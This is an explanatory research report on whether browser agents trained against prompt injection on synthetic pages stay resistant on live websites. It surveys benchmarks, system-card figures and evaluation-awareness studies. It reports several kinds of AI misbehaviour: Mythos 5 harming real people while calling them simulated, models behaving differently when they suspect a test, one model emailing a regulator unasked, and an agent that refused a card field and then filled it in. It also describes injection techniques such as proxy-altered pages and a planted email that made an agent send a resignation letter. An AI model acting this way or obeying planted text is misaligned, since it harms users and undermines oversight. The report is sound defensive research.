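Here is an example with invented numbers. Before training, attacks succeed in 20% of runs on every kind of page. After training, they succeed in 2% of runs on pages that the agent recognises as fake, and still in 20% on all other pages. The agent recognises 90% of synthetic test pages as fake, and mistakes 5% of live pages for fakes. The attack success rates are then:

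synthetic = 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%

live = 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%

Training lowered the success rate of prompt injections by 16.2 points on synthetic pages but only 0.9 points on live websites, so the transfer ratio (the live reduction divided by the synthetic one) is about 0.06. Testing on new synthetic pages wouldn't reveal this gap if they had the same signs of being fake as the training pages.

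An agent trained only on artificial-looking pages has little reason to learn this rule, because being careful everywhere earns the same reward and doesn't require judging whether a page is fake. This changes if the agent also practises ordinary tasks on real pages without attacks. Attacks then appear only on artificial-looking pages, so caution on real pages only causes delays and mistaken refusals. A developer who teaches browsing on real sites and resistance to injection on synthetic ones could create this pattern by accident, much like the pop-up shortcut.

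An agent might instead obey an injection on a mock page because it assumes that no real person can lose money or data there, which would make its attack success rate higher in the test than on live sites. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. Simulation awareness means that a model thinks its surroundings aren't real, which may inflate misbehaviour. Evaluation awareness, as the paper uses the term, means that it thinks someone is testing its alignment, which may hide misbehaviour. A remark such as "this shop looks fake" could reflect either, so it doesn't show whether the measured attack success rate is too high or too low.

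Agents don't reliably become careful on simple synthetic pages. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (2026) describes a framework that generates malicious sites in a sandbox. The sites come in hundreds of page types and visual styles and use thirty methods to extract private data from agents. In tests of twelve recent models with three kinds of agent software, agents leaked sensitive data even when the prompt explicitly told them not to share it. Classifiers meant to block dangerous content also had trouble detecting the sites.

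The abstract of that study doesn't report how leakage varied with page type or visual style. That comparison would be useful, because less leakage on the crudest pages might mean that agents were reacting to how the pages looked. It still wouldn't directly measure resistance to injection, because the sites contain no injections or hidden text. The agents gave data to a site designed to collect it, which is a different failure from abandoning the user's request to follow someone else's.

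### Models can tell

Researchers usually use "evaluation awareness" more broadly, to mean a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than used for real. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without saying so or acting on it.

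The most relevant evidence on recognition comes from *WARP*, a 2026 study of injection benchmarks for browser agents by Li, Chew and colleagues. It covers 4,608 runs by six frontier models on four benchmarks, including WASP. When asked to classify the purpose of a run, the models identified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the same models call ordinary browsing a test, since a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

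*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making models choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one about half the time. Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 10% of pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%, Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. The simulated tests came from Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation and writes the results of the tested model's actions, much as a web world model does.

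Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, reduced the difference by cutting real coding sessions partway through and having a model continue them towards a situation that would test the agent. In comparisons with other real sessions, a judge preferred the continued sessions 42% of the time, the sessions they came from 43% of the time, and tests invented from scratch 29% of the time. A similar method for web agents would begin with a recording of real browsing and simulate only the last few pages, including the injection.

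Small details can reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents running a simulated habitat with a crew. The agents noticed equipment readings of zero at the start, placeholder names for the crew, and identical timestamps on two readings taken at different times. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Mock websites could easily have similar faults, such as reviews that all have the same date or an order number of 12345.

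A model can also recognise a test from the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task by running ordinary tasks from real use inside the test environment. An injection that demands a password might look like a test even on a realistic website. Making the pages more realistic would not fix this, but making the injection less conspicuous might.

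### Models don't always say so

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the models would act against people outside the exercise. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers afterwards asked an open question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time.

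Neither figure directly measures what the model recognised while working. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They say prompted recognition is probably closer to an upper bound, since the question itself may give the model the idea. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly argues that a later question can't show whether the model recognised the test during the original task.

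That paper describes a way to detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. Researchers had earlier trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data in Python code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. If the hints appear and the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model has probably recognised one silently. This works only because training linked the hints to evaluations, so it can help check a method of measuring awareness but can't directly measure awareness in an ordinary web agent.

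Some newer models often say they suspect a simulation. In the same cybersecurity challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in fewer than 10%. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of another part of their analysis because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. Simulated web pages may be less useful for testing such a model, even if they worked well with older ones.

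If a model doesn't say a page is fake, that is also only weak evidence that it thinks the page is real. After the habitat simulator's builders corrected its clock, names and readings, agents stopped calling it a simulation in their reports. The builders acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the agents believed it was real.

### Does recognition change what they do?

*WARP* provides causal evidence from injection tests. Adding an explicit cue that the run was an evaluation reduced the attack success rate by at least a tenth of its original level. The models may already have suspected a test in many of the runs without the cue, so the total effect of awareness could be larger than the effect of the cue. An explicit cue is also much stronger than an odd address or a placeholder name, so the result can't show how much those smaller signs matter.

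Results outside web browsing differ by model and task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several:

- Schoen and colleagues, in the 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models against scheming (pursuing hidden goals). They found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent, so part of the measured improvement may have come from recognising the test.
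- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted reasoning about evaluation into open models' thoughts and found that it had a limited effect on benchmark behaviour.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning raised the rate at which Kimi K2.5 refused requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who directly changed models' internal signals of test awareness. The effects on safety behaviour varied in size and direction across models. Applying a single correction for awareness to every model's attack success rate would therefore be unreliable.

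Refusal results are also a poor guide to how models respond to prompt injection, because an agent that meets planted text still has a legitimate task to finish. Extra suspicion could help the agent ignore the text, or make it abandon the task.

#### When a model calls real people simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues were investigating an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people uninvolved in the exercise, while stating that they were simulated. The model treated something real as fake, which is the dangerous form of the second error.

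The follow-up experiments suggest that the false belief did not cause the behaviour. The researchers recreated the situation without access to the real internet and put evidence in the model's notes that one of the people was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that its planned action was harmful and outside the exercise. Even with 16 additions, it continued the action in every run they observed. Five other models also frequently continued after answering that the action would harm real people.

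The model's reasons for calling people simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that one person was an AI agent because their project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. The researchers describe this as likely motivated reasoning, in which the model's wish to complete the task influences its conclusions about its situation.

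A study that only counts how often agents call a page fake can't show whether the remark makes them less careful. Agents that make the remark might obey injections on the page more often than agents that don't, but they may have already been about to obey and made the remark as an excuse. Only an experiment that changes the page and nothing else can separate these explanations.

#### When a more realistic test changes the results

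Ahlqvist and colleagues made their simulated tests more realistic. For each step, the simulator wrote four drafts, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the simulator revised them twice. The draft that looked most like real use became the next step. The table shows how often the tested model judged the finished test more realistic than a real transcript, and how the score for concerning behaviour changed.

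| Model tested | Realism, ordinary test | Realism, revised test | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The increase for three models doesn't establish that they had been hiding bad behaviour in the less realistic tests, because the revisions also changed the situations. Harmful requests became less obvious and more gradual, and the tests became longer. Sonnet 4.6 refused the blunt version of a harmful request but went along when the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, but the revised tests no longer contained the situations that triggered this. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the mixed results to these differences in content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect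 of knowing that a test is fake.

The cybersecurity challenges instead compared different models in the same situations. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious unauthorised step in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 0% to 1%. The later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. If a web agent scores better on WASP than its predecessor, that improvement could also come partly from recognising the test.

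### An experiment that changes only the signs of artificiality

To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers could build one working site and give it two appearances. Both versions would run the same code, offer the same tasks, and show an identically worded injection at the same point in the run.

| Sign | Artificial version | Plausible version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | A local address | An ordinary-looking domain on a private network | Links and page structure |
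| Names | "Test Shop" and "User 1" | Believable invented names | No famous brand in either version |
| Text | Repetitive filler | Realistic descriptions and reviews | Length, and all facts needed for the task |
| Dates | One timestamp everywhere | Dates that vary and a clock that advances | Prices and stock |
| Style | The same colours on every site | Different colours on each site | Positions and sizes of buttons |

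Keeping both versions of the page the same length makes the injection equally easy to find in each. Using a famous brand would add another difference, because the agent may already have learned how to use that company's site.

The procedure would be:

1. Run the agent on both versions, with and without the injection, using the same set of tasks.
2. Record partial attack success, full attack success and task completion.
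3. Count unprompted remarks about tests or simulations in the agent's reasoning.
4. Ask about the purpose of the run in a separate copy after it ends, so that the question can't affect the agent's actions.
5. Repeat some runs with an explicit note that the task is an evaluation, and others with an irrelevant note of the same length.

The explicit note checks whether the experiment can detect an effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a similar note in a test of bias, and the note increased remarks about evaluation and reduced bias in almost all the models. If the note changes the attack success rate but the artificial appearance doesn't, the agent reacts to being told about a test but probably not to these signs. The researchers could then change one sign at a time to look for smaller effects that cancel each other out.

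A difference between the two versions still wouldn't prove that the agent recognised a test. The agent might distrust a shop with filler text and a strange address because it could be a scam, as a sensible person would. To separate these explanations, the researchers could add a third version that looks like a careless but real shop, with spelling mistakes and a dated design but no signs of a test. If the agent is equally careful there, general distrust would be the better explanation.

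The experiment would need about 200 independent runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 20% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference between 10% and 5%, it would need more than 400. Repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Testing an agent only after injection training would show whether a page's appearance matters, but not whether the training caused the effect. To find that out, the researchers need to test the same agent before and after training. Suppose the attack success rate before training is 30% on the plausible version of the page and 28% on the artificial one, and afterwards it is 18% and 4%. Training would then have widened the gap by 12 percentage points, from 2 to 14.

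Researchers could train two copies of the agent on the same tasks and injections. In the first copy's training, all the attacks would appear on artificial-looking pages and all the clean tasks on plausible ones. In the second's, attacks and clean tasks would each be split evenly between the two kinds of page. If only the first copy became less careful on plausible pages, the likely cause would be the link between appearance and attack in its training, which a trainer could remove by using both kinds of page for attacks and clean tasks alike.

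## Evidence from live sites and deployed products

A real website has no placeholder names or odd addresses that might reveal a test, but planting an injection on one could harm its visitors. Researchers therefore keep some parts of the live web and replace the rest.

### How to test near the live web without harming others

Testers can put the injection on a page they own. The agent visits it over the internet with its usual browser, and the page records what the agent clicks and types. This works even with a commercial agent whose internal records the testers can't see. However, the page has only the clutter and scripts that the testers thought to add. Other people's agents might also find it, so testers should restrict access and give the attack a harmless goal, such as clicking a button that only records the click.

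A tester can use test accounts to test an agent on someone else's site. The tester opens two accounts with an email service, sends an injection from one to the other, and asks the agent to deal with the inbox. The message passes through the service's own spam filter and appears in the service's real layout, behind a real login, and no stranger reads it. But a new inbox with three messages is much easier to handle than one somebody has used for ten years. The service's rules may forbid the test, and the tester may not be able to restore the account afterwards. The method also only suits private content, because a hostile product review, for example, would be visible to every customer.

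The tester can also alter the traffic between a real site and the agent's browser. A proxy like the one Kara and colleagues used for network faults adds the injection after the page leaves the server, so the rest of the page stays real and no other visitor receives the injection. But the injected text bypasses the site's moderators and filters, so the tester could insert something that the site would have removed. A proxy can also change any part of the page, while most attackers can only post a comment or buy an advertisement. And unless the tester blocks the agent's actions, a successful attack could make the agent place a real order.

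| Method | What stays real | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's own pages | The agent, its browser and the connection | The page, its other users and its reputation |
| Test accounts | The site, its layout, login and filters | The account's history and contacts |
| Altered traffic | Every part of the page that the proxy leaves alone | The way the injection reaches the page |

### Altered traffic: ClawTrap

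Zhao and Cui (2026), in *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation*, describe ClawTrap, a system that alters traffic for OpenClaw, a widely used agent platform. The agent runs on a cloud server, and its web requests travel through a private connection to the researchers' computer. A program there handles each request as follows:

1. It checks the address against a list of rules. For some addresses, it answers with a forged page from its own files, and the request never reaches the real site.
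2. It forwards other requests to the real site. When the response arrives, it can replace the whole page, put a pop-up on top, or change selected details such as a price.
3. It returns the result to the agent and saves a record of the run.

In the first of two attacks, Zhao and Cui asked the agent what was on bbc.com and replaced the page with invented news. GPT-5-mini summarised the invented headlines as if they were genuine. GPT-5.4 replied that this was "not the normal live BBC homepage", suggested that something on the network might be rewriting the page, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed instead.

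In the second, they asked the models what was on google.com and added an urgent false warning to the real page. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and a large Qwen3.5 model identified the warning as suspicious. GPT-5-nano described the page's title, language and code without raising any concern.

Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models are better at judging where their information comes from. The examples fit that conclusion, but there are only two, and the paper includes no success rates. They also don't test resistance to prompt injection, because the invented news contained no instruction to follow, and a model could be fooled by it without abandoning the user's request. GPT-5-nano's answer to the second request was poor because it didn't mention the warning, but a test of attack success would have counted that run as safe because the warning didn't divert the model from the request.

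The paper describes the experiments as real-world browsing, which is only partly accurate. In the BBC test, the agent requested a real address but saw none of the BBC's content. The Google test was closer to a live site because the agent saw a real page with one addition. However, Google's home page has few of the features that make live pages difficult, so a shop or a forum would have been a harder test. Zhao and Cui state that they redirected the traffic within their own environment and used invented credentials.

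### Instrumented pages: WebTrap Park

In *WebTrap Park*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a public testing service from instrumented pages, which contain code that reports a visitor's actions to the tester. Its 1,226 tasks cover harmful requests from users, prompt injections and deceptive page designs. A developer applies for access, runs an agent on their own computer, and sends it to the pages over the internet. The pages record which marked buttons the agent clicks and what it types into marked fields, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent.

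Wu and colleagues say that the platform tests agents on "live web pages", meaning pages that respond to the agent while it works. Most of the pages come from earlier research datasets, and each task runs in its own container. No business or community uses these pages, so they are not live sites in the usual sense.

The first results cover open-source agent software combined with various models, but no commercial agents. Injections against Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 28.4% of the time with Skyvern, 41.2% with Agent-E, and 33.0% or 48.5% with Browser Use, depending on whether the agent received screenshots. With GPT-4o, the success rate varied less, from 20.8% to 28.8% across four kinds of software.

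These rates count every failed attack in the agent's favour, so they can include what Evtimov and colleagues called security through incompetence.

### Separating resistance from incompetence: WebTrap Farm

The same group addressed this problem in a successor, WebTrap Farm. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, give each attack a matching task without the attack. If an injection is meant to make the agent download a file, the matching task is a plain request to download that file. Each attack then has one of three outcomes:

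- The agent does what the attacker wants, and the attack succeeds.
- The agent doesn't do it, but completes the matching task. This counts as a successful defence.
- The agent does neither. This counts as a lack of ability, and the researchers leave it out of the rate.

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + successful defences)

Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, defences stop 50, and 30 fail because the agent can't use the page. The ordinary attack success rate is 20%. The adjusted rate excludes the 30 attacks that failed because the agent couldn't use the page, so it is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%.

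The collection has 158 injection tasks, 187 tasks with deceptive designs and 160 harmful requests from users. The injection pages come from EIA, the dataset of altered real pages described earlier. The attacker wants the agent to enter private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

The researchers tested six versions of open-source agent software with seven models each. This software, which they call a harness, passes the page to the model and turns the model's answers into clicks. They also tested two commercial products with their default models: Claude Computer Use with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table shows the adjusted rates. For the open-source software, these are averages over the seven models.

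| Agent software | Injection tasks | Deceptive designs |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |

The commercial products resisted injections better than five of the six open-source harnesses. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safeguards. The difference could also come from the models, because the products used models that the researchers didn't test in any open-source harness.

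The same model can resist injections at very different rates depending on the harness. Across all three kinds of attack, GPT-4o resisted in 83.8% of the counted cases with Agent-E and in 42.9% with Skyvern 2.0. A developer who trains a model against injections with one harness and deploys it with another could therefore see a large change in resistance, even if the pages were identical.

#### Attacks without an injection

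Some of WebTrap Farm's injection tasks contain no injected text. The page still has the dangerous element, such as a credit card field on a course selection form, but no instruction to fill it in. Wu and colleagues use these tasks to measure how often an agent does something unsafe without an injection.

SeeAct fell for the deceptive design in 50.0% of tasks without an injection and 49.4% of tasks with one. The planted instructions apparently made no difference, and the agent mostly filled in the fields it found. Browser Use without screenshots was slightly more likely to fall for a deceptive design when the page made no attempt to persuade it (41.3% against 36.3%). After inspecting the logs, the researchers suggest that obvious attack wording can make a model more cautious, while an unexplained form field doesn't.

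A model trained to ignore planted instructions might still enter a credit card number in any form with a field for one. If the test counts that as a successful injection, any figure in the injection column could include such cases, and the training will seem to have failed on these pages even if the model ignores every planted instruction. Subtracting the rate at which the model enters the number without injected text from the rate with it would better measure what the injection adds.

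#### Where the agents stopped an attack

The researchers also changed individual parts of the software, without any training, and tested the changes using GPT-4o and 100 attacks from web pages. Agent-E divides its work among several roles, and its planner normally receives a summary instead of the user's original request. Giving the planner the original request raised the share of remaining attacks it stopped from 19.4% to 43.6%. Removing a reminder of the user's goal from Skyvern 1.0 lowered the equivalent share from 70.7% to 54.1%.

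One failure suggests why live sites could be harder. Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that ended by asking for a credit card number. It first refused to enter one, because its instructions warned against giving out sensitive information. It then submitted the form successfully but didn't notice, so it started again. After several repetitions, it treated the field as irrelevant, then as necessary, and finally entered the number. Slow pages and unclear error messages could cause similar repetition on live sites, although this experiment didn't test that.

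Wu and colleagues list the controlled environment as a limitation and say that real deployments may involve more dynamic content. Their results show how commercial agents behave on unfamiliar test pages and are more independent than developers' own tests, but they don't include an attack success rate for a live site.

### OpenAI's training for Atlas

Developers can also test their own products and train them again when they find a weakness. In December 2025, OpenAI described this process for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. It trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker works like this:

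1. It writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator predicts what the Atlas agent would do on reading the text, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, and also looks for improvements to its monitoring and other safeguards.

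OpenAI's attacker sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. This should help the attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says the attacker can produce harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers hadn't reported.

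OpenAI then gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards. This is the clearest case discussed here of a model being trained on simulated injections and then used on live sites. But OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update. Even if successful attacks on users became rarer, the new safeguards or a change in attackers' behavior could have caused the drop.

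None of the studies and company reports discussed here tests a model against the same injections on live sites before and after training on synthetic pages, so they don't measure whether resistance carries over.

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out when a task doesn't need an account, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to give narrow instructions. These precautions limit the damage from an attack whether or not the training worked.

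### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its models in a browser. In a comparison of company documents, VentureBeat describes the test for Claude Opus 4.8 as internal, with 129 environments. The figures therefore come from the developer's own test environments, not from attacks on people's browsers.

#### The model and its safeguards

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published separate attack success rates for the model alone and for the model with other safeguards. The attacker could adapt and had 100 attempts per environment. The rates include only attacks the model encountered, so attacks it never reached don't lower them.

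| Model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.5 without them. Users benefit from the combined protection, but the figures in the last column are weak evidence of how well the model's own training works.

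Claude Opus 4.5 was also tested in WebTrap Farm, where attacks on it had an adjusted success rate of 36.0% on injection tasks across the six open-source harnesses. Anthropic's figure for the model alone was 8.0%. The tests differ in their pages, attacks, software and scoring, and some of WebTrap Farm's tasks contain no injected text. The two figures don't contradict each other, but neither would have been a good prediction of the other.

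#### Claude Opus 5

In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report released with the model, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.30% when it doesn't. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 31.5% and 17.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates, 0.93% and 1.01%. These figures don't cover later models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

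Anthropic published the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 and the rate for Opus 4.5 with different releases, so the fourfold difference could come from a change in the attacker or the environments rather than in the models. The comparison between models within the Opus 5 card is more useful.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is presumably the result with safeguards, since the card gives a success rate of 3.70% without them. It is a good result, but zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet. They aren't a random sample of live websites, so the rate there could be higher.

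#### Does one test predict another?

Anthropic's models were also tested on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, that isn't specific to browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The table shows them beside the browser results from the Opus 5 card.

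| Model | General test, within 15 attempts | Browser test, no safeguards, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look almost equally robust in the general test, but in the browser, attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four in the general test and the best in the browser. The two tests measure different things, so only the rankings can be compared, and they hardly agree. If resistance carries over this unevenly between two controlled tests, a good score in either is weak evidence about live sites.

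The general test also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI measured much larger improvements with its own attacker. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-5.5 had already benefited from training on earlier versions of GPT-Red. Another is that resistance to GPT-Red's attacks carries over only partly to other attacks.

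#### Why the number of attempts matters

VentureBeat quotes results from the February 2026 system card for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The actual success rate of 78.6% suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. An average over all scenarios doesn't show this difference, which an attacker on a live site could exploit.

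The same caution applies to the 1.4% figure for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, which is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. If an attacker had 100 independent attempts, each with a 1.4% chance, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. The successes probably clustered in a few environments, so the true chance may be much lower than 76%, but we can't tell how much lower from the published average.

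Comparing companies is harder still. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers known injection attacks that arrive through connected services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta's published test for its Llama models used AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks. None of the three provides a browser figure to compare with Anthropic's.

### Injections on public pages

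The attacks in all these tests come from researchers and developers. Google looked for attacks that other people had put on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, which saves two to three billion pages a month, in three steps:

1. A program searched for well-known injection phrases, such as those that address AI systems directly.
2. Gemini judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
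3. People checked the results.

Most of the initial matches were harmless text from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. A guard model that reacts to the same phrases would raise false alarms on these pages, and an agent helping a security researcher would visit them often.

The remaining injections had a range of purposes:

| Purpose | What the text tried to do |
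|---|---|
| Prank | Change an assistant's tone |
| Guidance | Have an AI summary include useful context |
| Promotion | Make an assistant recommend one business over others |
| Keeping AI out | Ask agents not to read the site, or send them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Obtain private information |
| Destruction | Delete the files on a user's computer |

Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and at least one looked like an experiment by the site's owner. It considered the destructive example unlikely to work. It didn't find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025. Forcepoint, a security company, also found harmless and malicious injections on public pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

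The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which Google takes as a sign of growing interest among attackers. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each monthly archive. The archives range from two to three billion pages, so a larger one could account for much of the increase.

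The search method is also more likely to find crude attacks. It begins with familiar phrases, so it would miss an injection that reads like an ordinary notice from the site, and Google acknowledges that it might miss uncommon wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a page saved once can't show an injection that appears only to certain visitors. The low sophistication was found only among attacks that this search could detect, and more sophisticated ones may exist.

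#### How these attacks compare with training attacks

Most injections in the training projects are more aggressive than a prank or a crude command to delete files. DMAST's attacker tries to obtain a password, AdvSim2Real's adversary tries to make a task fail, and GPT-Red revises its text until an attack works. An agent that resists these attacks should have little trouble with the simpler ones.

Promotional text is a different problem because an agent may follow it and still finish the user's task without taking any forbidden action. Suppose a shop adds text to its page instructing agents to rank its products first. A program that checks only whether an order exists would give full marks even if the agent bought a worse product for the user. To train against this, a developer would need to know which product the agent would have chosen without the injected text.

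Some instructions on public pages also deserve attention. For example, a site's owner may ask that AI summaries include a safety warning, or that agents stay away. An agent that had learned to ignore every instruction on a page would ignore these too. Developers would have to decide which of these requests an agent should respect before adding them to training pages as harmless examples.

Another difference is that the page that never finishes loading uses up the agent's time and computing budget, so the attack can succeed without the agent obeying any further instructions. Resistance to planted instructions would help only if the agent refused to follow the link to the page. Once the page is open, the agent would need a limit on how long it waits or how much it reads.

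### Why few incidents don't show robustness

If most injections on public pages are crude, users may report few successful attacks even when their agents are easy to fool. An incident becomes public only if an agent encounters a capable attack, the attack works, somebody notices, and that person reports it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents each perform 10 million tasks on live sites. One task in 100,000 involves a capable attack, so each agent faces 100 such attacks. The attacks succeed 20% of the time against the first agent and 2% against the second. One successful attack in 20 leads to a public report.

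| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attacks met | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 2 |
| Expected public reports | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no reports at all | 37% | 90% |

The first agent is ten times as vulnerable, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that nobody will report an incident involving it. An absence of reports would therefore be only weak evidence that an agent is robust.

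Reporting is also likely to be uneven. A user would notice a resignation letter sent to their boss, but might never learn that hidden text had influenced a product recommendation. If the agent leaks an address or a password, the damage may appear months later with nothing linking it to a particular page. Developers can see more than the public. OpenAI says it watches for attacks on its products and adds the methods it finds to its training, but its account of Atlas doesn't include the number of attacks.

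The number of attackers can also change quickly. Google argues that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. As agents become more capable, a successful attack is worth more, and attackers can use agents to write and test injections with little effort. In the example, a hundredfold increase in capable attacks would raise the number of successful attacks on the weaker agent from 20 to 2,000, even if the agent stayed the same.
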